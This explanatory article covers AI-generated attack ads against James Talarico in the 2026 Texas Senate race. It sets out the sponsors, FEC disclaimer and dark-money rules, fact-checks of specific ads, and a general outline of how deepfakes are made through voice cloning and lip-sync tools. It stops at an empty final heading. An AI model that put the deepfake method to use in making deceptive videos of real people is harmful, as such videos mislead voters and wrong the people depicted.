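# AI attack ads against James Talarico in the 2026 Texas Senate race

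## The Texas Senate race and the people in it

During the 2026 campaign for US Senate in Texas, Republican committees, outside groups and the campaign of the Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, released AI-generated videos of the Democratic nominee, James Talarico. These videos are deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings, made or altered with AI, of real people saying or doing things they never said or did.

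Two of the videos became better known than the rest. In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group aligned with President Donald Trump, released a 15-second video (the dress ad) in which an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things", a song from the musical *The Sound of Music*. Paxton's campaign released its own video, "King James", in September. In it, an AI-generated Talarico rewrites the Bible and delivers a monologue. Talarico won the election on 3 November 2026.

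### The candidates

Talarico, who is 37, represents part of the Austin area in the Texas House of Representatives. From 2011 to 2013 he taught sixth-grade English at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio, where nearly all his pupils came from low-income families. The Texas Tribune (2026) traced his politics to those two years. While campaigning, he often told the story of a pupil named Justin, who lost his therapist because of a budget shortfall. Talarico first ran for the state House in 2017 and won his seat the following year. In 2025 he was a joint author of a Texas law that requires social media platforms to remove sexually explicit deepfakes when people report them.

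Talarico is the grandson of a Baptist preacher and a student at a Presbyterian seminary, and he often uses the Bible to argue for progressive policies. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that his Senate campaign focused on affordability, public education and criticism of wealthy donors' influence.

Few people outside his district knew Talarico until he began to sit for long podcast interviews and post heavily on social media. Cooper (2026) observed in *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani* that this habit had given his critics "hours and hours of material to mine", and that conservatives started uploading clips as soon as he won the nomination. More important for the AI ads, the recordings captured his voice and showed his face from many angles, and anyone could freely copy them.

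Paxton has been attorney general of Texas, the state's chief lawyer, since 2015. He is a close ally of Trump and ran on immigration enforcement and conservative policies. In 2023 the Texas House, which his own party controlled, impeached him. The House accused him of misusing his office to help an Austin property developer, with allegations of bribery, abuse of public trust and retaliation against whistleblowers (Radcliffe, 2026, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*). Paxton denied wrongdoing. The state Senate acquitted him, and he kept his post.

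Paxton and Talarico had faced each other in court before they became opponents in the Senate race. In August 2025, Talarico and 50 other Democrats stayed away from the Texas House to deny it the quorum it needed to pass new congressional maps. Paxton sued to have 13 of their seats declared vacant, including Talarico's. The Democrats returned before the Texas Supreme Court had ruled, and the court dismissed the case in May 2026.

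### The calendar and the state

The Texas Secretary of State's *Important Election Dates* lists 3 March 2026 for the primary, in which each party's voters choose a nominee, 26 May for the primary runoff and 3 November for the general election. CBS News' *When are the 2026 Texas primary runoff elections?* (2026) explains that Texas holds a runoff between the top two candidates when nobody gets more than 50 per cent of the vote in a primary. Early voting in the general election ran from 19 to 30 October.

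Talarico won the Democratic primary outright with 52.4 per cent of the vote, beating Jasmine Crockett, a member of the US House. In the Republican primary in March, neither Paxton nor the sitting senator, John Cornyn, who was first elected in 2002, won a majority, so the two went to a runoff. Trump endorsed Paxton a week before the runoff, and Paxton won it by nearly 28 percentage points. The Democrats therefore had a nominee twelve weeks before the Republicans did, and during that time Republican committees in Washington could attack Talarico without knowing who his opponent would be. The date of the general election also matters, because a Texas law makes it a crime to publish certain deepfake videos within 30 days of an election (the 30-day ban).

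A close Senate race was unusual for Texas. The state had last elected a Democratic senator, Lloyd Bentsen, in 1988, and no Democrat had won any statewide office there since 1994. The Democrat who had come closest to winning a Senate seat since Bentsen was Beto O'Rourke, who lost to Ted Cruz in 2018 by 2.6 points, or roughly 220,000 votes. Trump carried Texas by nearly 14 points in 2024.

Paxton was part of what made 2026 different. Cobler reported that Republican leaders had warned that nominating him could cost the party the seat, and Cooper reported that Democrats in March were hoping Republican voters would nominate him. Paxton's record was well known by then because Cornyn had spent months and about $100 million advertising it. Talarico was the newer figure. The Texas Tribune (2026), describing the first day of the general election, wrote that Paxton and his allies were using moments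 from Talarico's archives to define him early as "an out-of-touch liberal".

### Who pays for an ad, and who has to approve it

A candidate's campaign, a party committee and outside groups paid for the AI videos of Talarico. Outside groups are organisations that buy election ads but are not campaigns or party committees. The main party committee here is the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate. Federal law treats the three kinds of sponsor differently, which determines whom a voter can hold responsible for a video.

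The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees money in federal elections, sets the disclaimer rules for campaign ads. Under the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, an ad that a campaign authorises and pays for must state that the campaign paid. On television and radio, the candidate must also say that he or she approved it. A television ad must either show the candidate full-screen making the statement or play the candidate's voice over a picture of the candidate at least 80 per cent as tall as the screen. This "stand by your ad" requirement does not apply online, where a video ad needs only a notice of who paid, visible for at least four seconds.

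A party committee may work with its candidate on an ad or act alone. If they plan the ad together after the nomination, its notice must state that the party paid and that the candidate authorised it. The law also capped how much a party could spend in coordination with its candidate until 30 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the cap. The NRSC had challenged it in 2022, and the other plaintiffs included JD Vance, then a Senate candidate. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held that the government may restrict campaign finance only to prevent corruption, in the narrow sense of money in exchange for official acts, and that limits on contributions to candidates, together with disclosure, already serve that purpose. Parties and candidates must still publish the contributions they receive.

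Outside groups usually fund ads through "independent expenditures". The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as spending on a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, and that the sponsor makes without consulting or cooperating with a candidate or party, or acting at their request or suggestion. The amount is unlimited. The candidate who stands to gain therefore does not approve the ad, and if the candidate takes part in making it, it no longer counts as independent. The ad must carry a notice that names the group, gives its address, telephone number or website, and states that no candidate authorised the message. On television and radio, a representative of the group must also say that the group is responsible for the content.

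Whether the public can find out who funded an ad depends on the legal form of the group that ran it. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates, must report its donors, while a nonprofit generally does not have to. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains that people can look up a nonprofit's ad and its price, but not who funded the group. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose report then lists only the nonprofit as the source of that money. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* therefore cautions that the original source is not always disclosed.

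| Sponsor | Example in this race | Who approves the ad | What the ad must state | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Paxton's campaign | The candidate | That the campaign paid; on TV and radio, the candidate's spoken approval | Public |
| Party committee | NRSC | The party, plus the candidate if they plan the ad together | That the party paid, and whether a candidate authorised the ad | Public |
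| Outside group acting independently | Citizens for Sanity | The group alone | Who paid, and that no candidate authorised the ad; on TV and radio, a spoken statement of responsibility | Public for a super PAC, often secret for a nonprofit |

These rules have two gaps that matter for AI videos. First, the notices described in *Advertising and disclaimers* concern money and approval, and none is an AI label, meaning text that tells viewers the ad was made or altered with AI. Second, the FEC's list of "public communications" covers messages on other people's websites and platforms only if the sponsor pays to place or promote them, so a video that a group posts to its own social media account without paying to promote it appears to fall outside the list.

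### How a deepfake is made

The sponsors did not need a film crew or Talarico's participation to make the ads. A deepfake of a person speaking requires a script, a voice and a face, and commercial or freely available software can generate the voice and face. The description below covers the general method, not how any particular ad was made.

The maker starts with a script, either newly written or copied from things the person has really said or posted. The later steps are the same whether or not the words are genuine.

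The next step is to clone the voice. *TriDF* (2025), a test collection for software that detects deepfakes, describes voice cloning as building a model of one person's voice, often from a very small audio sample, that captures its tone, cadence and style. The maker then types in the script, and the model generates the speech in that voice.

The simplest way to produce the face is to take real footage and change only the mouth. MuseTalk, a program that *BabelFake* (2026) lists among current methods, works on a compressed numerical version of each frame. It regenerates the region around the mouth so that the lips match the new sound, and leaves the person's identity, expression and head position unchanged. Other programs need no footage. They start from a single portrait and use the audio to generate the lips, expression, head movement and sometimes the upper body.

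Those methods produce a talking head. To show a real person in a place they never visited or in clothes they never wore, the maker uses a generator that learns the person's appearance from a few reference photographs and then produces images or video of them in new poses and settings. The maker can also give the generator one still picture and a written instruction, and it turns the picture into a moving scene.

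*A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025) shows how little source material a deepfake needs. The researchers used a short stretch of audio from public interviews with the actor Angelina Jolie and a frontal image from the video to produce a clip of her speaking new words with matching lip movements. The method required no extra training on her voice or face, and it tolerates background noise. The researchers called the output "absurdly realistic", though they were judging their own work. A politician with hours of podcasts online has supplied far more material than they used.

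### Reciting, rewording and inventing

Selectively editing real footage can mislead people about an opponent's views. In one clip that circulated after the March primary, Talarico says that the southern border should have "a giant welcome mat out front". The clip cuts the rest of his sentence, which Cooper gives as "and a lock on the door". Someone making a deepfake has a wider choice of methods, and the videos of Talarico used three.

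In some ads, the AI figure speaks words that the real person did say or write, and the false part is the performance. In March the NRSC released a video that it had made, according to its announcement, "to visualize Talarico reading his own words", which came from old social media posts. The video opens with an AI Talarico beaming in front of a Texas flag and calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat (Reuters, 2026). Talarico did write that, but in a post lamenting mass shootings of Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, and he never filmed the video. Even a word-for-word recital adds something to the post, in this case a smile, because someone has to choose the facial expression and tone of voice.

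Others reword real remarks, changing, joining or extending them so that the figure gives a speech the person never gave. People also did this to Talarico without AI. In a committee debate, he had said that there are six biological sexes, referring to people with chromosomal variations. By the end of May, The Texas Tribune reported, both Trump and the chair of the Republican National Committee had claimed that he believed in six genders, which is a different claim. "King James" has him deliver a whole monologue made this way. Two outlets with opposite sympathies disagreed about whether this was fair but described the ad in nearly the same terms. The conservative Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back — with James Talarico’s own words* (2026) approved of the ad but still called the speech a "fictional monologue", built from comments that Talarico had actually made. The LGBTQ magazine The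 Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) called it a "fictional sermon" made out of his real support for LGBTQ equality.

Other ads show the figure doing something the person never did. In the dress ad, for example, Talarico did not actually wear that dress or sing that song. In June, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (2026) examined the Citizens for Sanity videos and compared them with the NRSC's earlier one, in which at least the posts were real.

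Someone checking an ad can compare a recital with the original post word by word. They have to check a rewording phrase by phrase, and will usually find that some of it is accurate, which gives the sponsor a defence. With an invented scene, they can look up only the opinions it caricatures, though viewers may also find this kind the easiest to recognise as made up. A single video can mix all three, with a genuine quotation in one line and a fabricated one in the next, both in the same cloned voice.

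## January to March 2026: AI ads in the primaries and a video of Talarico reading his own posts

Candidates in Texas were using AI in their ads before Talarico won his nomination. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that the Republicans Cornyn and Paxton and the Democrat Crockett used it in the primaries. Much of what they made was plainly a joke or a cartoon, but the NRSC's video of Talarico, released on 11 March, looked far more like real footage.

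### AI in the primaries

On 16 January Paxton's campaign released a 39-second ad in which AI-generated versions of Cornyn and Crockett dance together. According to the Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn*, they two-step in cowboy boots in a honky-tonk, swing dance in the Senate and waltz in front of the Capitol. The joke refers to a 2024 interview in which Cornyn said that it was hard to pass bills without "a dance partner" and that he had offered to be Crockett's.

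The ad alternates the fake dancing with real clips of Cornyn and Crockett complimenting each other. The narrator claims more than these clips show, saying of the pair, "Privately, they're perfectly in step," as quoted in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). But Cornyn has repeatedly criticised Crockett, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *John Cornyn's Campaign Uses Very Tactic He Called 'Phony' The Same Day* pointed out.

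Texas law did not require an AI label, but Paxton's ad included a disclaimer, in tiny white text in its last seconds, that AI had generated "certain video content" and that this was "satire that does not represent real events". Few viewers would have needed the disclaimer to tell that the ad was fake. The Texas Tribune noted that the dancers move unnaturally, people in the background have no faces, and the whole thing looks like animation. But Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people scroll quickly and mistake parody for the real thing.

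Crockett treated the ad as free publicity. Style Magazine's *AI Attack Ad Escalates Texas Senate Primary as Crockett Responds* quotes her as saying, "Thanks for keeping me on the airwaves, at no cost to me." Her campaign added that Paxton was attacking her for working with Republicans on opioids and hunger, which most voters would like. In these replies, neither Crockett nor her campaign complained about the use of AI.

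Cornyn told CBS Texas that the ad was "absolutely silly" and "pathetic", and that people who see a phony ad will assume the message is phony too. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that his own campaign unveiled an AI ad the same day, a Monday, though the Tribune dates his post of it to Wednesday, 21 January. It targeted Wesley Hunt, a US House member and the third main candidate in the Republican primary. A fake Hunt appears with a Pomeranian in a series of invented scenes while the narrator repeats "that dog won't hunt". The ad had no AI label, and the Tribune judged it more sophisticated than the others it reviewed. Hunt said he found most AI ads "pretty entertaining" and advised Cornyn to use more AI because it made him look younger.

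On 17 March, during the runoff campaign, Cornyn used the same technique against Paxton in a parody of the B-52's song "Love Shack". Fox 7 Austin's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated 'Love Shack' parody ad* describes a man resembling Paxton riding in a car with two women, whose faces are covered by black squares reading "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The lyrics allude to records from Paxton's impeachment trial.

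Crockett's campaign used AI mainly to promote her. In December 2025 she posted a cartoonish video, from a parody channel called Diaper Diplomacy, in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. An ad of 8 February ends with her standing in front of a huge crowd. Google's AI tool Gemini identified that image as made with Google's AI. The Tribune saw blurred faces and body outlines in it, but cautioned that the video's quality made certainty impossible. Her campaign spoke of "hundreds of hours of real craft" and did not address whether it had used AI. Axios later stated as fact that it had. A fake crowd misinforms voters about how much support a candidate has, although it doesn't attribute false statements to an opponent.

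Talarico had also appeared in AI images by then. Cornyn posted a series of cartoons, rather than deepfakes, that showed him as "Taxula", a fanged vampire in a suit clutching a tax bill in misshapen fingers.

### The NRSC's "dramatic reading"

Five months earlier, the NRSC had used the same method on Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. During the October 2025 government shutdown, Schumer told the news site Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us". The site published the remark only as text. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the NRSC's 30-second video, in which an AI-generated Schumer repeats the sentence and grins. The ad left out his explanation that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care. When reporters objected, including some from right-leaning outlets, the NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, replied on X that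 people could "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose".

The Talarico video came out eight days after he won the primary. The Washington Examiner first reported it in *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). CNN's Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the video runs 85 seconds and that no earlier NRSC deepfake had shown a candidate talking in a lifelike way for so long. The AI Talarico talks to the camera for more than a minute, compared with one sentence for the AI Schumer.

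A narrator introduces "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets". The AI Talarico, in a blazer and open-collared shirt, then reads five passages and comments on them. Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist, described the editing in The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*. The posts appear over the figure's mouth, a deep echoing voice repeats chosen words, and the last post ends with a scream effect that TikTok users add to clips of painful falls and failures. Flugrath argued that covering the mouth makes Talarico harder to read and therefore slightly strange. It would also help hide bad lip-syncing, though nothing indicates that the NRSC did it for that reason.

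The NRSC published a transcript, and the table compares the AI Talarico's lines with the record.

| What the AI Talarico says, in order | Real or invented | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh I remember this one" | Invented | No known source |
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" | Real | Post from 2021 |
| "So true, so true" | Invented | No known source; follows a second voice repeating "White men" |
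| "Oh I love this one too!" | Invented | No known source |
| The Texas Capitol can be hostile to trans people, and his office was the first there to put pronouns on its business cards | Real | Post from 2021 |
| "Oh this one is touching" | Invented | No known source |
| Christians used scripture to justify bullying trans children, and in his faith "God is non-binary" | Real | Post from 2021, about a bill on school sports |
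| As a white man he is open to "the same radicalization", but he learned better values young, and not every white boy is so lucky | Real | Post from 2021, in the same thread as the line on radicalised white men |
| "Should have been a preacher" | Invented | No known source |
| "Oh and best for last!" | Invented | No known source |
| He was the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 | Real | Post from 2013 |

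(Dale heard "so touching" where the NRSC's transcript has "touching".) The AI figure speaks roughly 170 words, about 30 of them invented. The invented words all portray Talarico as delighted with what he wrote, and they contain no policy or factual claims.

The ad also left out context for Talarico's real posts. He wrote the post about radicalised white men after a gunman killed eight people at three Atlanta spas on 16 March 2021. The line just before it, which Fox News' *TX State Rep. Talarico* quotes, listed the victims of that shooting and two others. According to The Texas Tribune, the next post in the thread linked to an article about a Department of Homeland Security report, written during Trump's first term, which found that white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat. The ad omitted both, so a claim that Talarico had backed with a government finding sounds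 like a personal opinion about white men.

In the original thread, "the same radicalization" refers to the men who carried out the shootings. The ad moves that passage after the posts on pronouns and on God, where the phrase has nothing nearby to refer to. It also omits a later part of the thread, in which Talarico blamed online platforms whose algorithms lead people from "funny memes to white nationalist propaganda" and called on schools to respond. That part explains why he was writing about young white boys.

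### The label and how real the video looks

The NRSC labeled the video "AI GENERATED" in small text in the bottom right corner, above the committee's logo. The label appears for about three seconds near the start, then becomes slightly smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the AI Talarico speaks. The larger, darker version returns for the last five seconds. The label is on screen for almost the whole ad, much longer than Paxton's label in January. It is also much more necessary, because this video has no faceless dancers to show viewers that it is AI-generated.

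Dale asked Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in digital forensics, to assess the video. Farid called the face and voice "very good" and found one flaw, a slight misalignment between sound and picture. Otherwise he considered it "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake. He also said he had not noticed the label when he first watched. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that other viewers could easily miss the label too, since most of them saw the ad while scrolling through a feed and had no reason to look for it.

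A more visible label might not have solved the problem either. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some were told beforehand that the video was fake, a far more explicit warning than faint text in a corner, but it still influenced them. The confessions were fictional, however, and most of what the AI Talarico says is not. The result therefore applies best to the made-up parts of the NRSC video, which are the asides and the performance.

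Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, took a milder view of the label. She saw it as a sign that campaigns are moving from hiding their use of synthetic media to disclosing it to viewers. Megan Sullivan, a Democratic consultant, doubted that campaigns would accept real openness. Discussing the Schumer video in Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'*, she predicted that committees would stop making such ads if they had to label them properly.

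### Real words in a synthetic mouth

The NRSC defended the video by saying that Talarico had written the posts. Rodriguez said that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words", and an unnamed source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that "all we have done is visualize them". This defence has a good deal of merit because the posts are real. Voters have an interest in what a Senate nominee has written about race, gender and religion, and nobody would have called the video a deepfake if a narrator had read the same posts aloud.

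Farid said the NRSC could have put the quotation in the Schumer video over a photograph, as campaigns often do, and that a deepfake is not the same thing. He said that even if the posts in the Talarico video are real, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive. Nicolas Magalhaes, another Democratic consultant, made a similar distinction. He told the same panel as Sullivan that campaigns have always clipped and remixed what opponents said, but that the opponents had "actually spoke[n] those words".

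Research on video supports part of this objection. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* cites a 2021 study by Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to believe an event happened if they see it on video than if they read about it, but that video is barely more persuasive than text. If the same is true of the NRSC ad, the video would do little more than text to turn viewers against Talarico's opinions, but it could convince them that he really gave this reading.

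The paper's own experiments, with 2,215 participants, are more reassuring, because people were better at telling real political speeches from fabricated ones when they could see and hear them than when they had only a transcript. But checking the words doesn't help expose a fake video that recites real posts. A suspicious viewer who looks them up will find that Talarico did write them, and may conclude that the video is genuine too.

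The asides, which make up about a sixth of what the figure says, are not Talarico's words, so the NRSC's defence that it had only visualised his words is untrue of them. Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made the comments, and the source who defended the ad had no comment on them.

The asides also misstate Talarico's views, though more in tone than in principle. In an interview with The New York Times that month, after the primary, he said that he still held the principles behind the posts but "probably would have said them differently". The video instead shows the AI version of him loving the wording.

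The most damaging line in the video is "So true, so true". The AI Talarico says it after he reads the line about *radicalised* white men and the second voice repeats only "White men". A viewer can easily hear him endorse the shorter version, which is much more hostile and which he did not write. The NRSC's announcement also drops "radicalised" and says that he called "white men" the greatest domestic terrorist threat. It accuses him of "advocating for open borders" as well, although no line in the video concerns the border.

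Calling the asides jokes would be a fair defence of a sketch with an actor in a wig, but it is weaker here because the figure looks and sounds like Talarico, and the only explicit notice that it isn't him is text that Farid overlooked. The NRSC could still argue that the narrator's promise of a "dramatic reading" tells the audience not to take the asides literally. If the committee had cut them and kept every word that Talarico wrote, its "own words" defence would have been accurate, though the objection to the synthetic performance would have remained.

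### The replies

Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for limits on political deepfakes. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told Common Dreams (*'This Should Be Illegal'*, 2026) that the video was "a disgrace" and that the NRSC should take it down immediately. He called the watermark "all but invisible" and said it was closer to an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency.

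Talarico's campaign said much less about the technology. Its first statement, to the Washington Examiner, did not mention AI. In it, spokesperson JT Ennis said Cornyn, Paxton and their billionaire backers were "scared of James Talarico" and were lobbing "stale attacks". Ennis later told Dale that the Republican candidates were making deepfakes "to mislead Texans", although a party committee, not a candidate, had made this one. The campaign did not dispute the posts and declined to answer the Tribune's questions about them.

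Flugrath thought Talarico should go further and embrace what he had written, since the NRSC had in effect "cut a trailer" for his values. Talarico had already tried this with genuine footage. When Senate Republicans circulated a clip of him comparing Christ to a deported immigrant, he reposted it with "I approve this message". By Flugrath's account, his post did six times as well as theirs.

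## June to August 2026: outside groups show Talarico singing in a dress and operating on a child

The NRSC based its March video on posts Talarico had actually written. Two outside groups made up much more of their material. Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads about him in June, and in August the American Principles Project showed him as a surgeon about to operate on a young girl. The dress ad and the surgeon ad are both about medical treatment for transgender children, and both attribute to Talarico a position he does not hold.

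### The dress ad

The dress ad lasts 15 seconds. The AI Talarico wears a black dress and apron like Maria's in *The Sound of Music* and sings four lines about transgender children. The first is a line from "My Favorite Things" with "Girls" changed to "Boys". The tune is less similar, and The Advocate's *Republicans run bizarre AI deepfake ad showing James Talarico singing* points out that it does not match the original melody. Salon's *Like water for fraud* says the head floats and jerks on a neck that is too small, and the backdrop looks more like new apartment buildings in Cleveland than the Alps.

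The ad has no AI label, according to The Advocate and Common Dreams (2026). Paxton's campaign and the NRSC had put small labels on their earlier videos. No rule required one, but a sponsor could easily have added it without weakening the satire. In a Republican primary in Kentucky that spring, an ad showing Congressman Thomas Massie in an invented romance with two Democratic congresswomen opened with a notice that it was satirical and AI-generated (Washington Examiner, *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*, 2026).

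The Daily Caller, a conservative outlet, first reported on the ad on 9 June, saying that Citizens for Sanity was spending "six figures" on it. Egan and Stein (2026) wrote in The Bulwark that the group had "proudly leaked" the figure. National outlets then described the ad and repeated its lyrics, which gave the group a good deal of free publicity.

The Advocate and Karlis, of the San Antonio Current, report that Citizens for Sanity bought television time in Texas, but neither names a station or says how often the ad ran. The group also posted the ad on X and advertised on Facebook. That same week, Talarico's campaign announced its first ad purchase of the general election, $800,000 for Spanish-language ads during World Cup matches on Telemundo.

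There is no evidence that the dress ad aired again in the fall. In September The Advocate referred to it as an earlier release. In *GOP super PAC quietly launches outlandish smear against Talarico*, Legum (2026) put spending on ads attacking Talarico over transgender issues at $37 million since 6 September. Three super PACs, not including Citizens for Sanity, accounted for more than $35 million of that. The rest could include another six-figure purchase, so these figures make a second run unlikely but don't rule it out.

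### What Citizens for Sanity is

Journalists disagreed about what kind of organisation Citizens for Sanity, the group that made the ad, was. Griffing, in *Pro-Trump PAC Drops AI-Generated Attack Ad of James Talarico In a Dress*, and Karlis called it a PAC, while Egan and Stein called it a super PAC. PolitiFact's reporter correctly called it a conservative nonprofit. Under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, it may take part in politics as long as that is not its primary activity, and unlike a super PAC, it can keep its donors secret.

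Former officials of the first Trump administration set up the group in June 2022. *Citizens for Sanity*, an entry in the online advocacy-group directory InfluenceWatch, lists Gene Hamilton as president, Ian Prior as secretary and John Zadrozny as treasurer. All three have ties to America First Legal, which Trump's adviser Stephen Miller founded, according to *Trump admin alums’ dark money group exploits loopholes to obscure spending*, a report by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW. Miller has called Talarico, who is not transgender, the "first transgender Senate candidate".

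Some of the group's funding is traceable because other nonprofits have to list the grants they make in their tax returns. Using these returns, InfluenceWatch found that in 2022 Citizens for Sanity received $43 million from Building America's Future, $28.7 million from the Freedom's Future Fund and $13.4 million from American Commitment. These grants total about $85 million, in a year when the group spent over $90 million on advertising. The people behind the donor organisations are mostly unknown. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes Building America's Future as funded by Elon Musk "and other donors", but that does not establish whose money it passed on in 2022 or who paid for an ad four years later.

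The group was much smaller after the 2022 midterms. Its revenue in 2023 was about $1.58 million, nearly all of it from a $1.55 million grant from Interstate Priorities. Impala's profile *Citizens for Sanity*, drawn from tax filings, shows revenue of $15,700 and spending of about $754,000 in 2024. Since the group had assets of $1.6 million at the end of 2023, it should have had somewhat under $900,000 left a year later. The public has no way to tell whether that money or new donors paid for the dress ad.

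The group may not have had to report the purchase to the FEC either. CREW explains that a group must report a television ad that names a federal candidate if it runs within 60 days of a general election, even if the ad doesn't tell people how to vote. Online ads are exempt. The dress ad came out 147 days before the election, and its lyrics don't mention voting. CREW says the group used the same gaps in 2022, when it spent at least $40 million on political ads in a few months and reported none of it to the FEC.

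### The lyrics and the record

The song has four lines, and they are not equally far from the truth.

| Line | What a viewer could take from it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Boys in white dresses with blue satin sashes" | He likes to see boys dressed as girls | He has praised transgender children; the line refers to no policy |
| "Girls dosed with hormones 'til they grow mustaches" | He favours giving girls male hormones | He voted against a ban on transition care for minors, which includes hormones |
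| "Changing the gender of all your offspring" | He wants to change the gender of other people's children, and of all of them | False; he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors, and any such care requires a parent's consent |
| "These are a few of my favorite things" | He loves all of the above | He said he loved the transgender children who had come to the Capitol to speak up for themselves |

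The last line probably alludes to an interview that the podcast *Superbloom* published in August 2023. The host asked Talarico what he loved besides family and friends. He named "the trans children" who had come to the Capitol the day before to stand up for their humanity, and said he mentioned them only because it was on his mind. He added that they should not have had to come, but that it was "an inspiration to watch".

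Republicans had been using a shortened version for months. In March 2026 the Republican National Committee's research account on X posted the exchange with the answer cut to "Trans children." The post had 1.3 million views, according to Common Dreams. The cut removed his praise of children for speaking at the legislature and made the answer sound odd and possibly sinister coming from a grown man. By the end of May Talarico was conceding that some of his old remarks were "cringy" and had "missed the mark". The Washington Examiner's *The GOP's 'low-T' strategy against Talarico in Texas* lists this one among them.

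Karlis instead traces the dress ad to the 2021 committee debate in which Talarico spoke of six biological sexes. The podcast is the better match because the song is about children and things the singer loves.

The line about hormones has some basis in his voting record. In 2023 Talarico voted against Senate Bill 14, which bans medical treatment to change a child's sex and passed the Texas House 87 to 56. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a PolitiFact check, reports that he also voted for all 18 Democratic amendments to narrow the bill, none of which passed. One would have limited the ban to surgery for minors. He also asked for a clause to end the law if state health officials found high-quality, long-term studies showing that certain therapies were safe and effective.

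These votes suggest that he could accept a ban on surgery but not on the other treatments. They aren't conclusive, because opponents of a bill often vote for any amendment that weakens it, and the bill he voted against would have banned surgery too. His later statements are much clearer. "I oppose gender reassignment surgeries for minors," he said on the podcast *Cogdell Law Uncensored* on 8 June 2026, one day before the Daily Caller revealed the dress ad. By September he supported a national ban on these surgeries.

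Citizens for Sanity had presumably finished the ad before he made the June statement, but it could have withdrawn the ad afterwards. Most of its AI ads were still on its X profile on 22 June, according to PolitiFact's review of them, *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

### The group's other ads, and the governor's image

Tuquero counted six AI ads about Talarico, which the group posted over several days. Besides the dress ad, the article describes three.

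In the border ad, an AI-generated Talarico sweeps the ground in front of a border fence and rolls out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome", while a group of tattooed men with guns cheer. The ad draws on a remark in which Talarico compared the border to a front porch and asked for both a welcome mat and a lock. Paxton and others had already left out the lock when they quoted him. The ad also adds the slogan and the armed men, who are the kind of visitors a lock is meant to keep out. A viewer who hasn't heard the original remark would conclude that Talarico wants to admit anyone, including violent criminals.

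The second ad shows Talarico as a dishevelled preacher standing in the middle of a street, with a sign around his neck that reads "God is nonbinary". He says that Jesus was "a radical feminist" who helped him reckon with his whiteness and masculinity. A woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact. The wording of the sign is close to what Talarico told the Texas House in 2021. He has since said that he meant to be provocative, and that human categories cannot define God. The ad invented the street, the sign and the frightened family, and these make a theological opinion look like a symptom of mental illness.

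In the third ad, two AI-generated women discuss a new language called "Talarico". The joke refers to a phrase he really used, "neighbors with a uterus", in place of "women" when talking about reproductive issues. The ad is not a deepfake of Talarico, because he does not appear in it and no figure speaks in his voice. It is also the fairest of the four ads, because it makes fun of how he talks without adding to what he said.

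Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told PolitiFact that "Ken Paxton and special interests in DC" were using AI to distort Talarico's likeness because they could not rely on facts. Ennis named Paxton first, though an outside group had made the ads.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also posted an image that week, which appears to show Talarico as a woman. The Advocate's *Republicans cannot stop generating images of James Talarico as a woman* identifies it as a blend of his face and that of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the left-wing congresswoman from New York. Tuquero dates the post to 9 June, and The Advocate dates it to Wednesday 10 June. Google's AI tool Gemini found that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the image.

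Abbott's caption was about a bill Talarico proposed in 2021 to bring Texas's net greenhouse gas emissions close to zero by 2050, which died in committee. Abbott called it "Texas' Green New Deal" and wrote that Talarico's record was closer to Ocasio-Cortez's than to the ideals of Texans. This is an ordinary political comparison, and two photographs side by side would have made it just as well. Merging the faces also suggested that Talarico was unmanly, as Republicans were doing with nicknames such as "Low-T Talarico", a reference to testosterone. Dave Carney, a consultant to Abbott, had described the aim to The Washington Times (2026) a few days earlier. He said Talarico would be "unrecognizable as a normal person" by the end of October at the latest.

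### How many people saw the June ads

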